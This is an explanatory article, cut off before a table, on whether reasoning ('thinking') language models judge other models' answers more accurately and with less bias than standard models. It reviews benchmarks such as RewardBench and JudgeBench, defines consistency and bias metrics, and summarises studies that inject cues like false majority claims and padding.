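# Do "thinking" models judge more reliably than standard models, and what do harder test items show?

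## What does it mean for a model to judge reliably, and how is that measured?

Developers of language models increasingly use one model, called a judge, to assess another's output. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). To find out whether a new chatbot beats the old one, for example, a developer can collect a few thousand pairs of answers and have a judge pick the better answer in each pair. Human graders could do the same work, but slowly and at much greater cost. Developers also use these verdicts in training, rewarding a model for answers that score well.

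The practice of using language models as judges took its present shape in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 expert-level human labellers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%. The paper also began the systematic measurement of judge bias, and the biases it found included favouring the first answer shown and favouring longer answers. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. Whether that makes their verdicts better depends on which property is measured, because a judge can do well on one and poorly on another.

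### Ways of asking for a verdict

In a pairwise comparison the judge sees a question and two candidate answers and names the better one. A minimal prompt might read:

> Decide which answer to the question is better. Ignore their order and length. Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer A: Sydney, the country's largest city. Answer B: Canberra. Reply with A, B or "tie".

Zheng and colleagues used a longer prompt. In it, they listed qualities to weigh (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail), warned against being swayed by order, length or names, and asked for a short explanation before the verdict.

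In scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a number, often from 1 to 10. Scoring scales better than pairwise comparison, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, but it can miss small differences. A judge forced to choose between two answers can name a winner even when they are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, and also score every answer separately. The average gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale, yet the judges kept naming winners when they compared the answers directly.

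The third format is multiple-choice selection, in which the judge picks the one correct option from a list. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used it for factual questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, with ten options each. This task is closer to answering questions than to grading answers, but each question has an undisputed right answer. In any of these formats, the evaluator can also put a reference answer in the prompt for the judge to compare against.

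### Thinking models and standard models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A model judge that must reply with a single letter has to choose its verdict in one step. If it writes an analysis first, the letter can depend on that analysis.

A model can be prompted or trained to produce the analysis. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4 to solve each maths problem itself before grading two answers to it, it accepted a wrong answer as right in 6 of 20 cases, down from 14 of 20. In many cases, though, GPT-4 copied the mistake in the candidate answers into its own working. A thinking model has been trained further, typically with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and as a result it writes long reasoning without being asked, checking its work and changing course along the way.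 This text, called the reasoning trace, usually appears in a marked block before the answer. A standard model gives its verdict without such extended reasoning, and it still counts as a standard model if it is prompted to write a paragraph of explanation.

Some models can reason before answering or answer directly, depending on a setting. Of these, Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, is the most convenient for judge studies. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its developers took a model already trained to reason and fine-tuned it on examples with reasoning and examples with an empty thinking block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) adds that only the flagship models were trained this way, and that the smaller ones learned both modes from the flagships' outputs. The flagship models could also answer when their reasoning was cut short, although they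 hadn't been trained to do so. This makes it possible to set a reasoning budget, a limit on how many tokens the model may use before it answers.

Whether a judge "thinks" depends on its settings as well as on which model it is. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and turned reasoning off in seven models that have a built-in reasoning trace, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their results for those seven are for standard judges.

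### Accuracy, consistency and lean

Accuracy is the share of items on which the verdict matches a correct label. For $n$ items, with verdict $v_i$ and correct verdict $v_i^*$ on item $i$,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[v_i = v_i^*],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Consistency needs no correct label. It is the share of verdicts that survive a change which ought not to matter. For swap consistency the change is the order of the two candidates. Let $c_i^{AB}$ be the candidate that wins in one order and $c_i^{BA}$ the winner in the other, identified by content and not by slot:

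$$\text{Swap consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c_i^{AB} = c_i^{BA}].$$

One minus this quantity is the position flip rate. The robustness rate, as Wang, Lou and colleagues define it, has the same form, but the change is a misleading cue, such as a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer the wrong answer. With $\hat{v}_i$ for the verdict after the cue,

$$\text{Robustness rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[v_i = \hat{v}_i].$$

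Finally, a reliable judge has no systematic lean, meaning that its errors and inconsistencies do not follow a predictable direction. To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues show the judge every pair in both orders and report $|P(\text{first}) - 0.5|$, where $P(\text{first})$ is the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot. Zero means no lean, and 0.5 means the same slot always wins.

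A ten-item example shows how far these can diverge. Each item has one right and one wrong answer, and each judge sees every item in both orders, so each judge gives twenty verdicts. Judge 1 always picks the longer answer, which is wrong on seven items. Judge 2 always picks the answer shown first. Judges 3 and 4 are right in both orders on eight items. On the other two, Judge 3 always picks the answer shown first, while Judge 4 always picks the answer shown first on one item and the answer shown second on the other.

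| Judge | Accuracy over 20 verdicts | Items right in both orders | Swap consistency | Position lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: longer answer | 30% | 30% | 100% | 0 |
| 2: first slot | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 3: right on eight, else first | 90% | 80% | 80% | 0.1 |
| 4: right on eight, else mixed | 90% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Judge 1 is perfectly consistent and has no position bias, but it is wrong 70% of the time. It is biased toward length, which reordering the answers cannot reveal. Judges 3 and 4 are equally accurate and equally consistent, but only Judge 3 would systematically favor whichever system an evaluator listed first.

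When the same candidate wins an item in both orders, each slot gets one verdict, so only inconsistent items can move $P(\text{first})$ away from one half. If there are no ties, the position lean can therefore be at most half the flip rate. Judges 2 and 3 in the table are both exactly at that limit.

Real judges can be both consistent and biased. In the 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of any judge (0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts on every rerun) and also the largest position lean (0.192). Rerunning such a judge and taking a majority vote helps little, because the errors repeat. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model, judging pairs that test whether an answer follows its instructions, was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

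Three complications affect how to read the published numbers.

- **Random variation looks like sensitivity.** Suppose a judge departs from its usual verdict on an item 10% of the time for no reason at all. Two runs will then disagree $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of the time, and the expected robustness rate is 82% even for a cue with no effect. The problem is not hypothetical: Yagubyan found that on average 13.6% of repeated verdicts went against the majority verdict for that item. (Those trials also shuffled the answer order, so some of the 13.6% may be position bias.) An evaluator needs a rerun without the cue as a baseline.

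- **A robustness rate has no direction.** When Wang, Lou and colleagues attached a false authority's endorsement to wrong answers in one preference dataset, GPT-4o changed 14% of its verdicts, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 80%. The rate counts those corrections as failures of robustness.

- **Raw agreement includes luck.** Cohen's kappa corrects for this: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues report 0.849 raw agreement with human labels for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench but a kappa of only 0.511, and they attribute the gap to chance. That seems to be only part of it. With the chance level of one third that they give, 0.849 would yield a kappa of about 0.77. Their raw figure leaves out ties, and the kappa probably includes them.

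### Matched pairs

Comparing any thinking judge with any standard one reveals little about the effect of reasoning, because models differ in so many other ways. Even within one family, Norman and colleagues measured a position lean of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the eight judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, accuracy and position flip rate had a correlation of −0.957, so a thinking model that is stronger overall will tend to look less biased whatever its reasoning contributes. Matched pairs, in which the thinking judge and the standard judge have the same or closely related weights, reduce this problem.

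The most closely matched comparisons use hybrid models, which can run with thinking on or off. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran small Qwen3 models in both modes with the same prompt content. The sampling settings differed because they followed the developers' recommendation for each mode. Temperature, which controls randomness, was 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without.

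A larger worry is that a hybrid model may still reason when thinking is turned off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, gave Qwen3 models maths and science problems with thinking off, and another model classed 92–100% of the outputs as containing reasoning outside the empty thinking block. However, one of their example prompts told the model to reason step by step, and a judge that may reply only with a letter has far less room to do so. They also trained models from a common base. On a maths test with thinking off, a hybrid scored 77%, compared with 53% for a model trained without reasoning examples, and the hybrid's outputs were about seven times as long. If the same holds for judging, comparing a hybrid with thinking on and off understates the difference between a thinking judge and a purely standard one.

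Later training can move the boundary again. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) finds that when developers apply reinforcement learning with thinking off, much of the gain comes from thinking-mode behaviour spilling over. How thinking is switched off also affects accuracy. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compares the official "off" setting with a thinking prompt that contains an empty thought, using several current models that take images and video. The models generate no reasoning in either case, but they score 2.0 to 6.4 points lower on accuracy with the empty thought.

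The other common pair is DeepSeek-V3, a standard model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and DeepSeek-R1, its thinking relative. Wang, Lou and colleagues use this pair, along with Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it trained to reason on R1's outputs. They overstate the design when they say it isolates the effect of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1 from V3's base model in four stages: fine-tuning on thousands of worked examples, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on both reasoning and non-reasoning data, and a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports about 600,000 reasoning examples in the second round of fine-tuning. Any of these stages could change which answers a judge favours, and training for helpfulness seems especially likely to. A difference between V3 and R1 therefore reflects this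 extra training as well as reasoning, whereas a hybrid pair at least holds the weights fixed.

### The recurring benchmarks

**MT-Bench**, from the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Its labels are human preferences. To test for position bias, they used the same model to generate two similar answers to each question, then had each judge compare the answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%.

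Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built **RewardBench** for reward models, which score answers during training, but it suits judges equally well. The task is to pick the better answer in each of 2,985 pairs, so guessing scores 50%. The pairs fall into four categories: Chat (358 pairs, mostly a strong answer against a clearly weaker one), Chat Hard (456, with trick questions and subtly off-target answers), Safety (740, on refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones) and Reasoning (1,431, with correct maths or code against flawed versions).

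**RewardBench 2** (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the harder successor to RewardBench. It covers factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus and ties (questions with several equally good answers). In every domain except ties, the judge must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original.

**JudgeBench** (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, late 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, and one is objectively correct and the other incorrect. JudgeBench runs every pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, as in the "right in both orders" column of the table above. It treats 50% as the level of random guessing, but a judge that tossed a fresh coin for each verdict would score only 25% under this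 rule. A judge that scores 50% might be right in both orders on half the items and pick whichever answer comes first on the rest. The same verdicts would score 75% on a benchmark that averages over the two orders.

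## Does thinking make judges of text more accurate?

Thinking judges are usually more accurate than standard ones, by a point or two in some cases and by about 20 percentage points at most. The gain is largest when the judge has to work out whether maths, code or logic is correct. It is small, and occasionally negative, when the verdict depends on a safety policy, a remembered fact or taste.

### Small judges on RewardBench

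Jayarao and colleagues ran Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the four categories of RewardBench. They showed every pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, standard | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| 0.6B, thinking | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| 1.7B, standard | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
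| 1.7B, thinking | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| 4B, standard | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 4B, thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

At 4B, thinking raised the average of the four RewardBench categories by 10.5 points, and nearly all of that came from Chat Hard and Reasoning. Chat had little room to improve. Safety had more room, but it gained only 3.5 points at 4B and almost nothing at the smaller sizes. The overall gain therefore depends on the mix of items. Reasoning makes up almost half of the benchmark, so averaging over pairs instead of categories raises the gain to 13 points.

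In the paper's table, thinking improved accuracy more in the Reasoning category than in Chat Hard at every model size: 18.8 points against 2.1 at 0.6B, 21.1 against 13.5 at 1.7B, and 19.0 against 18.7 at 4B, which is effectively a tie. This contradicts the paper's text, which claims that Chat Hard "consistently shows the largest accuracy gap" and concludes that reasoning is especially important for subtle or ambiguous comparisons. The steadiest gain came on the Reasoning pairs, which set correct maths or code against flawed versions and so give the judge something definite to verify.

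The smallest model scored 44.5% on Chat Hard, which is worse than guessing. Position bias would average out to 50% over the two orders, so the judge must be picking the worse answer for its content, and thinking barely changed that. Jayarao and colleagues infer that a judge needs a minimum level of capability. That seems right for Chat Hard and Safety, but the same model gained 19 points on both Chat and Reasoning with thinking.

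They also tried other ways to improve the standard judges, including a rubric, which is a short list of criteria written for each subset of the benchmark. On Safety, the rubric raised the standard 4B judge's accuracy to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% with thinking. The safety rubrics list what a correct refusal contains, and they penalise hedging and refusals of harmless requests. The labels on these pairs reflect a policy that a judge can't easily work out without being given it. The rubric did little for Reasoning (78.5%), and at 0.6B it made Safety worse. The results include no judge that had both a rubric and thinking.

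Thinking also took relatively little extra compute, which the paper measured in arithmetic operations. The 4B model used 1.5 to 2.5 times as many operations when thinking as in standard mode, depending on the category. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took 7 to 9 times as many and raised average accuracy by only 4.5 points. Adding a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it by 6 points for about 1.5 times the judge's compute.

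Thinking looks more efficient when measured in operations than in time, though. A model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write its reasoning one token at a time, so the wait grows faster than the operation count. Thinking also looks less efficient when measured in tokens, as the next study shows.

### Where the gains gather

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the thinking and standard modes of Qwen3 on response pairs from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Thinking raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. It used about six times as many tokens as the standard mode at 4B and 8B, and 19 times as many at 1.7B. The standard judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict, so these improvements are in addition to any gain from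 a short explanation.

On all three benchmarks, thinking improved accuracy most in maths and coding, relative to the extra computation it used. Accuracy improved little on safety and knowledge questions, and fell on some of them. Zhang and colleagues describe three patterns in individual cases to explain this difference.

Thinking helps when the judge must check the work to reach a verdict. In one JudgeBench item, the task was to count factors of 7, and one candidate answer miscounted the contribution of 49. The standard judge preferred that answer for its detailed explanation. The thinking judge calculated $\lfloor 50/7 \rfloor + \lfloor 50/49 \rfloor = 8$ and chose correctly.

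Thinking can be redundant when the better answer is obvious. When one candidate answer attributed Mars's red color to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, the judge picked iron oxide with and without thinking. This may not be true of easy comparisons in general. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent on easy comparisons when they had to give a verdict without first writing an explanation. On hard comparisons, the same change often made weaker models much less consistent, while a few strong ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or improved. Because the paper's results concern prompted explanations and consistency, they are only indirect evidence of whether thinking makes judges more accurate.

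The third pattern is over-expansion, in which the judge brings irrelevant considerations into the evaluation. The example is a medical multiple-choice question about testing vibration sense. The thinking judge criticised the better answer for not fully explaining the choice of tuning fork, and picked the other one. But it had also chosen the wrong option when working through the medical question, so its verdict may have followed from that mistake. The standard judge picked the better answer for a poor reason, which was that it found the answer more detailed. There is only one published example of each pattern and no count of how often each occurs, so the three patterns are best read as hypotheses.

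In *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of larger models. The models in each pair share a base model or belong to the same series.

| Pair (standard / thinking) | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 89.7 / 91.2 | 84.2 / 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 89.3 / 91.1 | 60.4 / 79.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct / Thinking | 89.9 / 92.0 | 74.0 / 83.9 |
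| Qwen3-Next-80B, Instruct / Thinking | 89.0 / 92.9 | 79.5 / 82.4 |

On RewardBench, the standard models all scored near 90%, and thinking added 1 to 4 points. On JudgeBench, the thinking model scored 3 to 19 points higher than the standard model in three pairs. Part of QwQ's gain over Qwen2.5 probably comes from other differences in their training.

DeepSeek-R1 is the exception, scoring almost 4 points lower than V3 on JudgeBench. Huang and colleagues trace the gap to knowledge questions and blame R1's "zero" training for making it hallucinate. That explanation doesn't fit well, because "zero" training normally means reinforcement learning without earlier fine-tuning on examples, and DeepSeek did fine-tune R1 first. But Zhang and colleagues also found that thinking judges were weak on knowledge.

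Thinking can make a small model a much more accurate judge. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B with thinking off and on. Its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.0% on JudgeBench, from 72.3% to 85.0% on RewardBench 2, and from 67.3% to 84.7% on LLMBar, which tests whether the judge prefers the answer that follows the instruction. With thinking on, the 4B model nearly matched the JudgeBench score of OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.6 with reasoning off (84.4%). GPT-5.6 reached 93.1% with reasoning on, at about twice the price per verdict.

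The comparison is not quite even, because the thinking judge saw each pair in only one order while the standard judge saw both. This doesn't account for the gain, since the standard judge averaged 62.9% on JudgeBench in a single order. The thinking judge was also limited to 4,000 tokens, and it reached that limit on 63% of the JudgeBench items. Subramanian then closed the reasoning block and required a verdict. Those forced verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the rest. On LLMBar the difference was much larger, 70.9% compared with 89.6%, though the items that reached the limit were presumably harder as well.

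The median verdict took 117 seconds. A 4B "decision model", which returns probabilities for a set of questions without writing any text, took 0.70 seconds. Both ran on a laptop's graphics processor that was also doing other work, so 117 seconds is a poor guide to speed on commercial hardware. GPT-5.6 took a median of 2.7 seconds with reasoning on. For someone grading thousands of answers on local hardware, however, the delay could easily determine which judge to use.

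### Why checking an answer resembles solving the problem

Without an answer key, a judge generally has to work out the right answer to a maths problem before it can grade a candidate answer. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) uses a simple model of this process, in which the judge forms its own solution, which is correct with probability $c$, and grades the candidate answer by whether it agrees with that solution.

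The same idea extends to a pair with one right and one wrong answer. Suppose that when the judge's own solution is wrong, it matches the wrong candidate with probability $q$, and that a judge whose solution matches neither candidate guesses. Then

$$\text{Accuracy} = c + \frac{(1-c)(1-q)}{2}.$$

With $q = 0.2$, a judge that solves 40% of the problems gets 64% of the verdicts right, and one that solves 80% gets 88% right. On this account, thinking improves judging because it improves solving. Thinking should then help little when a problem is so easy that $c$ is already near 1, or so hard that reasoning doesn't raise $c$. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives an example of the second case. Judges looking for solutions that reach the right answer by an illegitimate shortcut tend to miss them on problems they can't solve themselves.

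Giving the judge the correct answer is a good test of this account, because it raises $c$ without any thinking by the judge. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that models with similar solving ability also judged about equally well. When they put the correct answer in the prompt, judges of very different ability all reached roughly 95% accuracy. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one reference answer per question, with reasoning on, and gave it to 14 decision models. Eleven of them then scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 judging with reasoning. Producing the reference answer still takes thinking, but only once per question, which saves a lot when there are many answers to grade.

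Extra thinking should then add nothing once the judge has the answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten reasoning models very hard exam questions, each with a candidate answer and the verified solution. The judges classified 96.5% of the candidates correctly, and lowering their reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency. This result is somewhat weaker than it looks because, for 553 of the 600 items, the "correct" verdict was whatever at least 90% of the judge configurations agreed on, which guarantees high scores and leaves little room for any setting to make a difference.

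Solving ability doesn't fully explain how well a model judges. Checking an answer is sometimes easier than solving the problem. *Competence, Not Accuracy* notes that a judge may be able to reject an answer because its units are wrong, because it fails at a boundary value, or because one step of a proof doesn't follow. But Sun and colleagues found that models misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve, which they attribute to the models solving less well when the prompt asks them to evaluate. They therefore trained a 7B model to write its own solution before judging, and rewarded it for both the solution and the verdict. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 72.7%.

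The account also assumes that the judge solves the problem independently of the candidates, which judges don't always do. Zheng and colleagues observed in 2023 that GPT-4 tended to copy a candidate's mistake into its own working. A judge misled in this way can reason at length and still endorse the wrong answer.

### Where no fact settles the verdict

A judge can reason about which of two poems is better, but it has no reference solution to compare them with. Two people can disagree about the poems without either making a mistake that someone else could find. If the judge's task is to predict what human raters said, it needs to know their tastes, and long reasoning doesn't obviously provide that knowledge.

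In Subramanian's results, reasoning raised GPT-5.6's success rate from 74.4% to 91.2% at picking a correct response out of 16 to questions with a single answer. Reasoning made almost no difference when the model scored answers for helpfulness, where its correlation with human ratings was 0.431 without reasoning and 0.432 with it. Reference answers also stop helping when there is no single correct answer, and can do harm. A 4B decision model that judged by agreement with a reference fell from 93% to 70% on RewardBench 2's focus items, which have many acceptable answers.

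Sun and colleagues report a similar split for two 7B models from the Qwen2.5 series. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 4.3 points higher than the ordinary instruction-tuned version on pairs labelled for correctness (61.0% against 56.7%), but 0.6 points lower on pairs labelled by human preference. These two models also differ in ways other than reasoning.

Noisy or idiosyncratic labels also limit how well any judge can do. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares judges' ratings of summaries with those of an expert panel and a crowd panel. The correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 for the weakest judge to 0.550 for the strongest, while the correlation with the crowd stayed below 0.06. Three experts predicted the crowd's ratings just as badly, so the judges weren't the problem. The crowd workers agreed well with one another, which means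 they were measuring something, but not the same thing as the experts. A thinking judge that got better at the experts' task would therefore show no improvement on the crowd's labels.

Thinking can still help a judge of subjective qualities apply a criterion that the evaluator has stated. Huang and colleagues collected pairs in which one answer had the better overall rating and the other was better on a single dimension, such as helpfulness. They asked each judge to compare the answers overall, then on that dimension alone. Their reversal rate measures how often a judge that first picked the overall winner then switched to the other answer. All four thinking models had a higher rate than their standard counterparts. For example, R1's rate was 95.2% and V3's was 87.8%.

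Accuracy under the overall prompt was more mixed. Three thinking judges gained 2 to 5 points, while R1 lost almost 5. However, the labels look doubtful. In the paper's example, the overall rating is the sum of five ratings, including one for verbosity, and the "better" answer scores zero for both helpfulness and correctness. A judge that disagrees with such a label isn't necessarily wrong. A judge can also follow the evaluator's criterion and still be swayed by surface qualities, and all four thinking models did worse than their partners at resisting them.

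### Judges trained to reason about verdicts

Most thinking models learned to reason on maths and code, so any skill at judging is a by-product. Developers can instead apply reinforcement learning to judging itself. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to reason and then score two answers from 1 to 10. For the main reward, a model gained 2 points if it picked the same winner as the label and lost 1.5 if it got the winner wrong. It earned smaller rewards for scores close to the label's and for a gap between the two scores at least as wide as the label's.

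They tested the result on PandaLM, a set of about a thousand everyday requests with human verdicts. The table includes a model they fine-tuned on the same training set without reinforcement learning. F1 combines precision and recall over the possible verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained as a judge | 64.0 | 59.8 |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 73.6 | 68.0 |
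| JudgeLRM-7B | 78.3 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 72.5 |

JudgeLRM-7B clearly beats the fine-tuned model. The claim that it also outperforms the much larger R1 is based on F1; R1 is slightly ahead on plain agreement. On a second test set, labeled by GPT-4, reinforcement learning improved agreement by less than 2 points over fine-tuning. On PandaLM, the gain over fine-tuning was larger in categories where more of the items required reasoning. This fits the pattern in the hybrid pairs, although the trend is based on only five categories.

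Chen and colleagues also gave the model a small reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens. F1 fell from 75.1 to 71.3, and agreement didn't change.

Reinforcement learning can also improve one kind of judging while worsening another. Sun and colleagues tested two versions of RM-R1, another judge trained this way. The version built on an instruction-tuned model scored about 5 points higher than that model on both correctness and human preference. The version built on a model that already reasoned gained 3.7 points on correctness but lost 6.3 on preference.

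### Choosing when to think

If thinking helps on some items but wastes tokens or does harm on others, an evaluator would want to use it only where it helps. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a router, to choose the mode for each item. For training data, they ran both modes on about 40,000 labelled pairs and recorded which verdicts were right and how many tokens each used. The router chooses before either judge has run, based only on a numerical summary of the question and the two answers.

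Let $z$ be an item, $l$ its correct verdict, and $a$ the chosen mode (1 for thinking, 0 for standard). The router's rule $\pi$ solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[r(z,a,l)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[c(z,a)] \le C,$$

where $r$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the cost in tokens relative to the standard mode, and $C$ is the average cost the evaluator will accept. In effect the budget puts a price $\lambda$ on tokens, and the router should choose thinking when

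$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid z, 1) - \Pr(\text{right} \mid z, 0) > \lambda\,[c(z,1) - c(z,0)].$$

A router trained on one mix of questions may do badly on another. The full method, RACER, therefore optimises for the worst case among all mixes statistically close to the training data. In practice, this gives extra weight to the training items the router does badly on.

The clearest results are for Llama 3.1 8B paired with a version of it trained on R1's reasoning. Never thinking gave 67.3% accuracy, and always thinking gave 79.9% with 4.1 times the compute. Using the router to decide when to think gave 80.9% with 2.9 times the compute, while deciding at random gave 76.1% with slightly more compute than the router. The router can beat always thinking because it leaves to the standard model some items that only the standard model judges correctly.

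A simpler approach would be to let the judge decide when to reason. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 by asking the model, in standard mode, whether it needed to reason carefully about each pair. It answered yes for more than 99% of pairs at every model size.

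## Does thinking make judges of text less biased?

Thinking makes judges less sensitive to the order of the answers and to claims about which answer is popular. It does little to stop them being swayed by length, detail and polish, and on some tests of these the thinking judge does worse than the matching standard model. Much of the benefit seems to come from thinking judges being right more often and changing their verdicts less, whatever the cue.

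### How researchers inject a bias and score it

Most tests start from a pair of answers with a known winner and add a cue that should not affect the verdict.

| Bias | What the researchers change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Swap the answers, or move the correct option in a list | |
| Majority opinion | Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | "90% of people believe option A is better." |
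| Authority | Attach an invented source to an answer | A citation of a made-up textbook |
| Distraction | Add an irrelevant sentence about one answer | "Answer B will go hiking this weekend." |
| Length | Have a language model pad the worse answer | The same steps, told in more words |
| Polish | Give the worse answer headings, a confident tone or exact-looking details | "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." |

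The simplest score is the fall in accuracy. The robustness rate counts every changed verdict, including changes for the better. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, count only the harmful changes. Their bias sensitivity rate (BSR) is the share of originally correct verdicts that turn wrong:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the cue and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the cue}}.$$

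Items that the judge got wrong from the start don't count, which helps to separate bias from error, but random changes in verdict still count. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for these by sending each original prompt twice. They measure the excess, $E = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$, where CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same on a plain repeat and RR is the robustness rate. A judge that keeps 95% of its verdicts on a repeat and 85% after a cue has an excess of 10 points.

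It also matters which answer carries the cue. If only the worse answer carries it, a judge that distrusts the cue will look robust, or even more accurate than before. This probably explains why GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 became more accurate when Wang, Lou and colleagues attached invented citations to wrong answers (DeepSeek-R1 rose from 68% to 81%). Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that a citation makes the judge check more carefully. But when Lukassen and colleagues put invented citations on the better answers, the accuracy of five judges from 2026 fell by 32 to 39 points, and GPT-4o's fell by 14. These judges were avoiding whichever answer had the citation.

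### One model with thinking on and off

Jayarao and colleagues ran bias tests on Qwen3 4B in both modes, using a sample of 1,000 RewardBench items. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same after each change.

| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Majority claim | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Author named, such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" | 91.2 | 93.2 |
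| Demographic label added | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant note added | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Worse answer padded | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Thinking raised the average from about 85% to 91%. But there was no plain rerun for comparison, so some verdicts may have changed for reasons unrelated to the cue. The irrelevant note, about an assistant who volunteers at an animal shelter, can serve as a rough baseline. The majority claim changed 2.6 points more verdicts than the note did with thinking off, and 2.0 points more with thinking on. The researchers tested padding only on Chat Hard and Reasoning pairs, where it changed 10.4 points more verdicts than the note with thinking off and 9.4 points more with thinking on. The gap shrank clearly only for swapping the answers, from 5.8 points to 2.5. This correction is crude because the note may itself distract the judge, but it suggests that thinking mostly made the judge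 steadier in general.

Swap consistency also rose with accuracy. On Reasoning pairs, thinking raised accuracy by 19 points and swap consistency from 76.4% to 96.4%. On Chat pairs, where the standard judge was already very accurate, swap consistency was the same with and without thinking. A judge that has found the bug in one program will reject that program wherever it appears in the prompt.

### False majorities

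Wang and colleagues tested their DeepSeek pair, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, and a version of that Llama model trained on R1's outputs (R1-distilled 70B). They used 100 items from each of eight datasets and averaged three runs at temperature 0.7. Four datasets contain preference pairs: Emerton-DPO (mixed tasks), Orca-DPO (tutoring-style answers), Py-DPO (Python code) and Truthy-DPO (factual accuracy). The other four contain the ten-option factual questions, which come from MMLU-Pro.

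The majority test added a sentence claiming that most people favoured the wrong answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on the preference pairs before and after.

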